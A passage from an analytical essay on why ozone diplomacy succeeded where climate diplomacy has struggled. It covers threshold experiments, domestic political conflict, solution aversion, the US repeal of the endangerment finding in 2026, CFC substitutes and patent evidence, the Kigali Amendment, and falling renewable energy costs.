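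*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a 2014 follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their theory predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and behaviour did change sharply around that level. With the stakes of the first experiment, the dividing point is a range of possible thresholds about 16 chips wide, from 142 to 158. A player therefore has to know the threshold to within about 5% before contributing an expensive chip makes sense.

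Climate scientists are far from that precision. Even if they knew the exact temperature at which an ice sheet would collapse, they would not know how much carbon dioxide would cause that much warming, because climate sensitivity is also uncertain. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero, and that it never will.

### Whether students tell us about states

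Unlike governments, the ten students in the laboratory had equal resources, faced equal losses, and could not impose tariffs on one another or offer aid. They also played for minutes with their own money, whereas governments negotiate for decades and answer to voters. These differences could make governments better or worse at cooperating.

In some respects the laboratory game was easier than real climate negotiations. The players knew that a threshold existed and how likely each value was, while governments know neither. In similar games, groups did especially badly when nobody told them the probabilities. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what governments would do, but the pattern of ambitious targets and weak contributions closely resembles Copenhagen and Paris.

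However, thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because the ozone negotiators reached agreement without suspecting that there was a threshold for chlorine over Antarctica. Knowing the threshold may help countries cooperate on an expensive remedy, but they can also cooperate if the remedy is cheap or the treaty penalises countries that do not join.

An uncertain threshold may also prompt more action than no threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's (2013) experiment, players contributed more when they faced a possible catastrophe at an uncertain point than when they faced only gradual damage, though still not enough to prevent the catastrophe. Warning people about tipping points could therefore encourage them to act even if nobody knows where those points are.

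### Winners and losers inside countries

The models discussed so far treat a country as a single decision-maker with one cost and one benefit. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that this leaves out the main conflict, which is between groups inside each country that would gain from climate policy and groups that would lose.

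Suppose a policy costs 100,000 people in coal regions $2 billion a year and benefits 300 million other people by $3 billion. The country gains $1 billion overall, but each person in the coal regions loses $20,000 while everyone else gains $10. The losers have a strong reason to organise, and most of the winners will hardly notice the gain. In the ten-country model, this country would act without a treaty because the policy's benefits exceed its costs, but in practice it may well not.

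The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* makes the same objection to Sunstein's comparison of national costs and benefits. Even a carbon tax that replaced other taxes and did not harm economic growth would probably fail, because the industries that paid most would organise against it.

Aklin and Mildenberger argue that if the free-riding account is right, governments should tighten or relax their policies in response to what other governments do, and should do little until a treaty prevents free riding. They test both predictions and find good evidence for neither.

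Some well-known cases support them. Finland, Sweden and Norway introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before there was a climate treaty. Sweden has about 0.1% of the world's people, so it receives only a tiny part of the benefit of its own emissions cuts. The European Union and Japan ratified Kyoto in 2002, the year after President Bush rejected it.

The latest American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement is another test, and no country has followed the United States out. According to the Associated Press, UNEP found that US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, while every other major economy reduced its emissions or at least slowed their growth. The others did not immediately respond by emitting more, though one year is a short test and they may yet weaken their policies.

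Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute what such evidence can prove, questioning whether models of collective action imply that governments imitate one another or do nothing without a treaty. The ten-country model supports their objection. A country outside the treaty gains 1 from its own cut and pays the full cost whatever the others do, so it has no reason to copy them. A country with unusually low costs will cut alone. The absence of imitation therefore does not rule out free riding.

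In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger used survey experiments to study public opinion in ten major emitting countries. Support for more ambitious policy increased when a foreign government pledged to act unconditionally. A pledge to act only if others did too had no effect, although it should reassure people worried about free riders. People evidently care somewhat about what other countries do, but they do not seem to offer their support in exchange for action elsewhere.

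Policies that change when the government changes are better evidence of domestic conflict. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, though the country's interest in a stable climate had not reversed. A theory that treats the country as a single actor cannot explain these reversals.

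The domestic account does not easily explain other facts. Almost every government has pledged too little, including those with no large coal or oil industry to protect, and free riding is a simple explanation. The senators who voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution in 1997 also objected to exempting developing countries, which sounds like a worry about free riders. Aklin and Mildenberger could answer that the exemption gave domestic opponents a respectable argument. Republican opposition continued after China and India accepted duties under the Paris Agreement, which lends that answer some support. But China's pledges at the time allowed its emissions to keep growing for years, so American opponents could still call the deal unfair.

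Free riding seems to better explain why commitments are low in general, and domestic conflict why they differ so much between countries and from one election to the next. The two reinforce each other, since a coal company can argue that sacrifices at home are pointless while other countries keep polluting. Milner and a co-author criticise scholars in both schools for neglecting how unevenly warming itself will hurt people. As the damage grows, groups such as farmers and coastal property owners may organise for climate policy as effectively as coal regions have organised against it.

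### Solution aversion

The explanations above assume that people decide how serious a danger is and then consider what to do about it. *Solution Aversion* (2014), by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, argues that people's opinion of the remedy also affects their belief in the danger, so those who dislike the usual solution to a problem become more sceptical that the problem exists.

Campbell and Kay began with the familiar difference between American parties over climate science. In figures from their paper quoted by the blog The NESS, 60% of Republicans agreed with the science, compared with about 81% of Democrats. Campbell and Kay then ran experiments to see whether presenting a different solution would change people's answers.

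In one experiment, participants read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise this century and a policy for dealing with the warming. When the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When the policy relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

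Democrats can react the same way. In another experiment, about violent break-ins, the proposed solution was either stricter or looser gun laws. People who favoured gun control played down the problem when the solution was looser laws. This makes it less likely that the climate result is peculiar to conservatives.

The samples were small. Duke Today (2014) reports that the experiments had 120 to 188 participants, and only some of them were Republicans. If about 40 Republicans read each version, the difference between 22% and 55% would have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be much smaller than the reported 33 points.

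Two later studies support the original experiment's main claim, though neither repeated it exactly. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) had about 3,000 people in the United States and England judge a study of climate change. Participants who first read about geoengineering (technology to deliberately cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide) disagreed less along political lines than those who first read about stricter limits on emissions. Graham Dixon, Jay Hmielowski and Yanni Ma (2017) found that messages about free-market solutions made American conservatives more accepting of climate science.

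A survey answer may also express something other than belief. A Republican who rejects a temperature forecast after hearing about a carbon tax may doubt the forecast, or may be using the question to object to the tax. The difference matters less for politics than for psychology, because a government that publicly denies a danger to avoid a remedy will act the same way whatever its members privately believe.

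If solution aversion is common, disagreement about the danger cannot be resolved separately from disagreement about the remedy. Scientists could present more evidence and persuade nobody, because the audience is reacting to the tax it expects to follow. A more acceptable remedy might persuade the same people of the danger without any new evidence.

### American climate policy in 2025 and 2026

Recent American policy is a possible example on a much larger scale. The main steps were:

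| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | The United States notifies the UN that it is leaving the Paris Agreement, with effect a year later. |
| 7 January 2026 | President Trump orders withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. |
| 12 February 2026 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeals its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. |
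| 27 February 2026 | The United States notifies the UN that it is leaving the UNFCCC. |

The American exit from the UNFCCC takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so the United States has stopped taking part. Carbon Brief reports that American officials missed an IPCC plenary for the first time in March 2025, but that 55 authors from American institutions are working on the next assessment.

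It is legally uncertain whether a US president can withdraw from the UNFCCC alone. The Senate consented to the treaty in 1992, and the Constitution does not specify whether leaving a treaty also requires the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in a 1979 case about a different treaty. The usual view among American lawyers is that the president can withdraw without the Senate.

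The official reasons for the withdrawals mostly concern the remedy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) objects to "radical climate policies", global governance and wasting taxpayers' money, but does not argue that the climate is stable. Trump has gone further in speeches, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

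### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits for pollutants from new vehicles if those pollutants contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the act, and that EPA had to make a scientific judgment about whether they contribute to climate change. In 2009, EPA made the endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it began setting limits for vehicles the next year.

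When EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, one of its arguments was that the climate science behind the finding was unsound. The final rule dropped this argument. In EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency still has "concerns" about the earlier analysis but rests its decision on other grounds:

- The act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure.
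- Congress never clearly gave EPA the power to regulate greenhouse gases.
- Limits on vehicle emissions are futile, because even eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of measurement error.

The futility argument closely resembles free riding. Almost any single source of emissions is small compared with the world total, so every government could use the same argument to do nothing. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, reasoning that agencies usually deal with massive problems a little at a time.

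Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, identify something closer to solution aversion. EPA used to decide first whether a pollutant was dangerous and then, separately, what to do about it and at what cost. By their account, the agency now holds that it must consider the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it can find a danger. EPA replies in the rule that most of its legal reasoning does not depend on cost. Even so, if the two steps are merged, the cost of a remedy could prevent EPA from officially finding a danger.

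The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that several of EPA's legal grounds for the repeal still depend on disputing basic climate research. The criticism has some merit, because EPA describes the link between emissions and harm as too uncertain and remote to justify regulation.

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. States, environmental and health groups and some industry groups have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for arguments on the substance, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. The challengers had asked in July for a pause so that EPA could redo its futility analysis.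 In their motion, which the same post quotes, they noted that the proposal had relied on a report by a group of climate sceptics, and that a federal district court had found that the group violated transparency laws.

### Other motives for the American reversal

That ruling suggests a practical reason for leaving the science out of the final rule. A court can check a scientific claim against a very large body of evidence, but a claim about the meaning of a 1970 law might succeed before the current Supreme Court whatever the evidence shows. The final rule is therefore not evidence that the administration accepts the danger.

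Several motives besides solution aversion would explain the policy as a whole. Fossil fuel companies and the regions that depend on them gain from it, as the domestic account predicts. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) claims that the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion, which would appeal to a government that fully accepted the science but did not want to pay. The administration also distrusts international organisations in general. It has left the World Health Organization, and many of the 66 bodies on the January list have nothing to do with climate.

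Solution aversion predicts that opponents of regulation will be friendlier to remedies that do not require it, but the administration has not been. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that the administration was trying to block renewable energy while subsidising coal. Hare is a strong critic of the policy, but the administration has openly halted offshore wind projects that private companies wanted to build. Opposition to regulation alone would not lead it to do that, but a desire to protect coal, oil and gas would, as would a dislike of wind power itself. Solution aversion may help explain why many voters accept the president's doubts about climate change, but economic interests and party loyalty better explain the government's actions.

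Paul Edwards predicted such reversals in *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* (2023), arguing that major emitters were likely to abandon climate policies because they had done so before. Some reversals are easier to undo than others. A future president could rejoin the Paris Agreement within about 30 days once the United States was back in the UNFCCC, although lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the UNFCCC would need another Senate vote. But if the courts accept EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, even an administration that regarded climate change as an emergency could not use this part of the law to limit greenhouse gases from cars until Congress changed it.

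## What the ozone remedy cost and where the substitutes came from

EPA argued in 2026 that limiting greenhouse gases from American vehicles was futile because it would hardly affect the climate. In 1987, the same agency estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country made cuts. Companies already had cheap substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans, but they developed many of the other substitutes only after governments had agreed to restrict CFCs. The popular explanation for the favourable balance, that cheap substitutes already existed, is therefore only partly true.

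### The payoffs as Washington saw them

Sunstein compares EPA's estimates for the Montreal Protocol with figures for Kyoto compiled from the work of Nordhaus and Boyer. The amounts are in billions of dollars and cover only the United States.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| The Montreal cuts, made by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
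| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | $0.04 |
| The Kyoto cuts, made by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | $0 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. American prices rose by about a fifth between those years, so we should compare the ratios in the last column rather than the amounts. In the ten-country model, a country cuts without a treaty if its own benefit exceeds its own cost. EPA estimated that the United States met this condition for CFCs.

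Nearly all of the Montreal Protocol's benefit came from health. EPA expected that without controls, ozone loss would cause more than 5 million skin cancer deaths and more than 25 million cataract cases among Americans by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce these to about 200,000 deaths and 2 million cataract cases.

EPA also estimated how much of the ozone layer would disappear:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
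|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

EPA expected other countries to keep increasing their CFC production, so American action alone would have delayed the damage without preventing it. The delay would still have been valuable, but more than half of the possible benefit depended on what other countries did. The United States therefore wanted a treaty even though it had reason to act without one.

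The estimated benefit of Kyoto is low partly because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the protocol to have little effect on temperature, and partly because they expected warming to harm the United States less than most countries. Their cost estimate ranged from $91 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide to $852 billion if they could not trade at all. The $325 billion in the table assumes trading among developed countries only.

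Both sets of figures depend on the discount rate, since much of the harm lies in the distant future. Damage 100 years away is worth about 18 times as much today at a 2% rate as at 5%. But even if a higher rate reduced all of EPA's benefits 18-fold, they would still be more than nine times the cost. Kyoto's benefits would have to be 27 times larger to match its cost, or about eight times larger with worldwide trading.

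Sunstein also gives rough worldwide estimates. The Montreal Protocol would bring $1,131 billion in benefits by 2060 at a cost of $235 billion. Kyoto would bring $96 billion in benefits at a cost of $217 billion to $338 billion.

These numbers and EPA's come from different studies, so comparing them makes the United States alone appear to gain three times as much from the Montreal Protocol as the entire world. EPA counted American deaths until 2165, while the world estimate builds on a Canadian study that ends in 2060 and includes only 333,500 avoided deaths. We should therefore not take the ratio of 170 to 1 literally, but in both studies the benefits are well above the costs.

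### Whether the figures explain American policy

Sunstein argues that perceived costs and benefits at home largely determined the American position on both treaties. There is direct evidence of this for ozone. In early 1987, EPA supported strong controls, but others in the Reagan administration, including the Office of Management and Budget, were sceptical. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which Benedick called a "major break", then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, on either EPA's estimate or the industry's.

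The evidence is weaker for Kyoto. Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, three years after the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, so it cannot have influenced that vote. Politicians in the late 1990s could also choose among very different cost forecasts. A Clinton administration analysis found that Kyoto would add 4 to 6 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline and $70 to $110 to a family's yearly energy bill. An industry-funded study estimated 65 cents a gallon and $2,700 per household in total costs. Sunstein considers the industry figures wildly inflated but notes that they were widely publicized.

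Sunstein claims only that officials had an intuitive sense of what each treaty would cost and achieve, not that they based their decisions on formal calculations. This is plausible but hard to test, because much of the evidence for what officials perceived is what they then did.

In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Daniel Magraw, who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, disputes that cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in its climate policy. He says American positions emerge from bargaining between agencies with different duties and values. He lists other reasons for the rejection of Kyoto, including a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and its dislike of international law. The Senate had not even approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the security establishment, industry and environmental groups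 supported. The article's title comes from a 2001 White House ceremony, where one of Magraw's staff asked President Bush why he would not sign Kyoto. Bush reportedly answered that it "wouldn't be cool", although witnesses remember the exact words differently.

Magraw also rejects the figures themselves, and some of his objections are too sweeping. For example, he writes that cost-benefit analysis cannot take account of harms that market prices leave out, but economists estimate climate damage precisely because market prices leave it out. His objection to treating Kyoto as a complete policy is stronger. Developing countries had refused binding targets until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so part of Kyoto's purpose was to make a later and larger treaty possible. An estimate that stops at Kyoto leaves out the value of making that treaty possible.

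In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan of the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economy, point out that Nordhaus and Boyer had replaced a small chance of an enormous loss with a much smaller but certain loss. A government that thinks of emissions cuts as insurance might pay considerably more than this smaller amount to avoid a catastrophe. Orszag and Dinan agree with Sunstein that perceived costs and benefits matter, but they think his numbers omit one of the main reasons for acting.

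Sunstein himself cites the economist Stephen DeCanio's qualification that the projected health risks to Americans, the core of the case for the Montreal Protocol, looked so large partly because officials had chosen a low discount rate. That choice suggests some concern for future generations, though only for future Americans. President Reagan may also have had a personal motive for overruling the treaty's opponents within his administration. Some people have linked his decision to his having had skin cancer removed twice.

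The cost estimates seem to be a better guide to how much resistance each treaty would meet than to why particular politicians supported or opposed it. At an estimated cost of $21 billion, controls on CFCs gave few Americans a strong reason to fight them. In 1987, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for a cut in CFCs of at least half and their eventual elimination.

### From spray cans to refrigerators

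In the mid-1970s, spray cans produced about half the world's emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. They were also the easiest products to change. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how Americans boycotted CFC sprays after Molina and Rowland's warning. SC Johnson, a maker of household products, switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change. Other companies sold pumps, sticks and roll-on deodorants instead. Almost every American company had given up CFC propellants by the time the government banned their non-essential uses in 1978.

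These substitutes cost less than CFCs, yet most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays. In 1987, cosmetic and household sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's weighted use of ozone-depleting chemicals. European companies were already selling CFC-free sprays in the United States, where the law required them, while telling their own governments that no alternatives were available.

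A cheap substitute was therefore not enough by itself. It cost deodorant buyers nothing extra, but it took sales from the companies that made CFCs. Britain earned significant export income from CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers.

CFCs were harder to replace in other uses. Refrigerators and air conditioners need a fluid that evaporates at the right temperature, and manufacturers also used CFCs to clean electronics and make insulating foam. The most promising replacements resembled CFCs but contained less chlorine or none. CFC-12, for example, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine.

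Chemists had known about such molecules for decades, but they lacked a cheap way to make most of them in bulk, evidence that the molecules were safe to breathe, and equipment designed to use them.

DuPont had about a quarter of the world market for CFCs in the late 1970s. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that DuPont's research made the treaty possible. The company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. By this account, new technology made regulation easier, and the threat of regulation encouraged more technology, long before the 1987 treaty.

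But DuPont did not sell HFC-134a at the time. Manufacturers ended their research programmes around 1981, after estimating that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The new Reagan administration opposed regulation, so manufacturers had no reason to expect that customers would have to pay the higher price. The early research shows that a substitute was technically possible, but selling one became worthwhile only after another policy change.

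In 1986, DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFCs. The company made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, but they brought in only 2.2% of its revenue. It also expected to compete well with foreign companies in a market for substitutes. It worried most that production would move to countries outside a treaty. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy them.

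A team of experts assembled by EPA estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. CFCs cost only $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram, so a fivefold price increase would add $5 to $7 to the cost of filling a car air conditioner that held one kilogram. Redesigning and testing the air conditioner was a more serious expense.

The United States had proposed a 95% cut and the European Community a freeze, and in Montreal that September they settled on 50%. DuPont announced in March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

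### Dugoua's test of what came first

In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua used patents and scientific articles to find out when most of the work on substitutes took place. The figures below come from a version dated June 2023, which the journal accepted three days later.

Dugoua proceeded as follows:

1. She listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from a study of possible substitutes issued in December 1988, and two from histories of the ozone treaty.
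2. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule. (HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names.) This produced 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.
3. She compared the 14 molecules with a control group of 28 hazardous air pollutants. Industry uses these pollutants in similar ways, but they have nothing to do with ozone, so the treaty should not have affected research on them.

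Before 1987, the numbers of patents mentioning the substitutes and the control group had followed roughly parallel trends. A general boom in chemical research should have increased both numbers, so Dugoua subtracted the later increase for the control group from the increase for the substitutes.

Dugoua repeated the test with a synthetic control made up of pollutants. This time she treated the 14 molecules as one, because about 40% of the patents named more than one molecule and the first method counted those patents several times.

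| Method | Extra patents | Extra articles |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with 28 pollutants | Almost 400%, or 21 a year per molecule | 576%, or 13 a year per molecule |
| Synthetic control | 135%, or 84 a year in total | 177%, or 49 a year in total |

The patent figures cover 1988 to 1992 and the article figures 1988 to 1995. Dugoua's introduction gives the increase in articles as 500% rather than 576%. The two methods produce estimates that differ by a factor of about three, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even the smaller estimates mean research more than doubled.

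Dugoua counted patent applications for the substitutes month by month and found that they rose gradually, with the increase not becoming statistically significant until 1989. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty created a market, applications would have peaked suddenly once governments signed, as companies hurried to patent before their competitors.

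Of the 566 companies that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never filed such a patent before, but the other 13% produced more than half of the patents.

The check does not completely rule out a head start. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, applied for several patents that later inventors often cited. Dugoua accepts the two companies probably had an early advantage in some technologies, but most of their patents came after 1989.

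Consumer pressure could also have encouraged research, since the ozone hole was famous by then. But Dugoua identified six of the molecules that had only industrial uses consumers never saw, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, and patents on almost all of these increased sharply as well.

A bigger difficulty is that other things changed besides the treaty. Six months after the signing, the Ozone Trends Panel reported findings that gave companies another reason to expect a complete ban. The report affected CFC substitutes but not the pollutants in the control group, so the comparison cannot separate its influence from the treaty's. Dugoua's estimates also include the effects of ratification, national laws and the stricter cuts agreed in 1990 and 1992, so they are best read as the effect of the whole international effort after 1987, in which the treaty played a large part.

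### How much of the remedy was cheap from the start

In a passage Dugoua quotes, Sunstein thought American manufacturers had "already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" before the treaty. Barrett's model fits this view, since it predicts broad agreement only where cutting emissions is cheap or the treaty achieves little. Dugoua's findings contradict Sunstein on the timing but are compatible with much of the rest.

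Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, and they could make much of that cut with existing methods. Europe could change its spray cans. Garages could recover and reuse the refrigerant from car air conditioners. Food packaging companies could switch to HCFC-22, which factories already produced on a large scale and which American regulators approved for this use in 1988. Sunstein and Barrett are therefore largely right about the original treaty, to which EPA's $21 billion estimate applies.

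A complete phase-out was harder because it required replacements for the remaining uses in refrigeration, air conditioning and industry. Dugoua suggests treating the protocol as a series of agreements. A modest but binding cut forces companies to innovate, their innovations lower the expected cost of the next cut, and governments can then agree to a cut that was previously too expensive. Barrett's 1994 model cannot capture this process because it holds the cost of cutting constant.

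The dates support only part of Dugoua's argument. When governments agreed to the phase-out in June 1990, the increase in patents had been noticeable for little more than a year, and most of the new chemicals were not yet widely used. The governments must have relied on what companies expected to be able to do, and on much stronger evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone. Innovation that had already happened can better explain why they moved the phase-out to an earlier date in 1992.

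The 14 molecules were also only a small part of the solution. Andersen and colleagues estimate that fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs replaced only about 15% of the former uses. Companies dealt with the rest by using different technology, preventing leaks or doing without the product. The telephone company AT&T announced in January 1988 that it could clean electronics with a water-based process that worked as well as a CFC. Partly inspired by engineers at a Ford factory in São Paulo, other companies developed a way of soldering that left nothing to clean off. Dugoua's count would miss most inventions of this kind.

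Stephen Andersen, the lead author, organised EPA's expert team and later helped run the treaty's technology panel, so this is partly an account of his own work, but it is still useful for showing how customers influenced producers. Regulators had not finished approving HFC-134a, and no one was producing it commercially, when car manufacturers jointly announced that they would adopt it. The chemical companies could then build factories knowing that they would have buyers.

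### Keeping countries in and tightening the rules

Even with cheap substitutes available, a country could have stayed out of the protocol and sold CFCs to the rest of the world. The protocol reduced this risk by banning trade with non-parties. Parties also threatened to restrict imports of goods made using CFCs but not containing them, though they later judged this impractical.

The threat mattered most to countries that manufactured for export. In Thailand, an industry group found that multinational companies used 80 to 90% of the country's ozone-depleting solvents to make products for foreign markets. Staying out of the treaty could have cost such a country far more than replacing its solvents.

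Developing countries had other objections. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. Many developing countries also had less to gain, because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. The ten-year delay gave them time but no money for new equipment.

In 1990, parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of a factory or product that does not use the controlled chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2018, the fund had spent more than $3 billion on factory conversions, training and advice, including support for a national ozone office in each developing country. In 2009, the protocol became the first treaty that every UN member had ratified.

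We cannot easily tell whether the trade restrictions or the money did more to persuade countries to join the treaty, because both were in place when China and India joined. The fund paid only for what the treaty required, so a developing country that wanted to move faster often had to do so at its own expense.

Governments also needed to know which uses of CFCs they could end, and when. A company that depended on a chemical could say that nothing else would work. In 1988, the head of the UN Environment Programme set up a technology panel with committees for refrigeration, foam, solvents, halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) and other uses. Many members came from companies and armed forces that had promised to stop using the chemicals, so they had practical experience of the alternatives.

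Testing and training accounted for 90% of halon emissions, and members of the halon committee helped organise the research needed to do both without halons. Electronics experts from the solvents committee showed that ordinary water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment. These efforts persuaded governments to end halon production in developed countries in 1994, two years before the deadline for CFCs.

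Using industry experts had disadvantages. Andersen and colleagues admit that the foam committee promoted fluorinated chemicals too strongly and that the refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons. National regulators also checked substitutes themselves. In the United States, companies had to ask EPA to approve a substitute for each application, and EPA's list contains 1,001 such requests.

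Governments could act quickly on the panels' advice because they could tighten the limits on a listed chemical without a new ratification, through a change known as an adjustment. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 2016, parties had made six adjustments and five amendments. The table shows the most important changes.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
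| 1990 | Phase out CFCs by 2000; add two industrial solvents and more CFCs |
| 1992 | Bring the CFC phase-out forward to 1996 and the halon phase-out to 1994; add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| 2007 | Phase out HCFCs sooner |
| 2016 | Add HFCs (the Kigali Amendment) |

Under Kyoto, by contrast, new limits for the second period required an amendment, which entered into force on the last day of that period. Magraw sees the adjustment procedure as a response to the uncertain science of 1987. It suited that situation well because governments that disagreed about the size of the danger could start with a moderate cut and decide on the rest when they knew more.

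### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Some of the first substitutes caused problems of their own. HCFCs contain chlorine, so parties began restricting them just five years after the original treaty. HFCs do almost no damage to ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

According to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, uncontrolled use of HFCs could have added up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The Kigali Amendment should prevent 0.2 to 0.4°C of that warming. It requires developed countries to cut HFC use by 85% by 2036 and gives developing countries until the 2040s to cut theirs by 80 to 85%.

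The original treaty still has a net climate benefit despite HFCs, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010, efforts to protect the ozone layer would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the reduction Kyoto was meant to achieve in its first period. The first substitutes were a large improvement on CFCs, but companies and governments had to pay for a second round of changes to equipment and factories.

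The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The amendment is effectively a climate measure, but American manufacturers already had replacements for HFCs and supported it. It also sets binding limits for developing countries, though on a later schedule. The available replacements and the limits on developing countries removed objections that senators had raised to Kyoto.

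### How the ozone layer is recovering

Parties had phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals by 2017. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFC-11 stays in the air for about 55 years and CFC-12 for about 140, and old refrigerators and foam still leak CFCs. In the 2022 scientific assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic estimate has changed little since 2006, when scientists predicted 2068. The next edition is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

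The size of the ozone hole still varies a lot from year to year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it contained 36.7 million tonnes less ozone than normal, compared with an average of 50.1 million tonnes between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

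NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes the greater loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (Wang, 2026), WMO head Celeste Saulo also expects the layer to recover fully within decades.

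## Whether cheap clean energy has closed the gap for climate

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries can replace coal, oil and gas much as new refrigerants and cleaning methods replaced CFCs. If cheap substitutes lead governments to agree on a remedy, climate commitments should have become stricter as the prices of these technologies fell. Electricity from a new wind or solar farm now usually costs less than from a new fossil plant, so we can test this prediction against what governments have agreed.

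### How far prices have fallen

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables, compares technologies by levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of building and running a plant divided by all the electricity it produces. The table shows world averages per megawatt-hour, roughly what an American household uses in a month. IRENA's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025* gives the 2025 costs and the percentages, and the 2010 costs are calculated from them.

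| Technology | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | about $400 | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind | about $114 | $33 | 71% |
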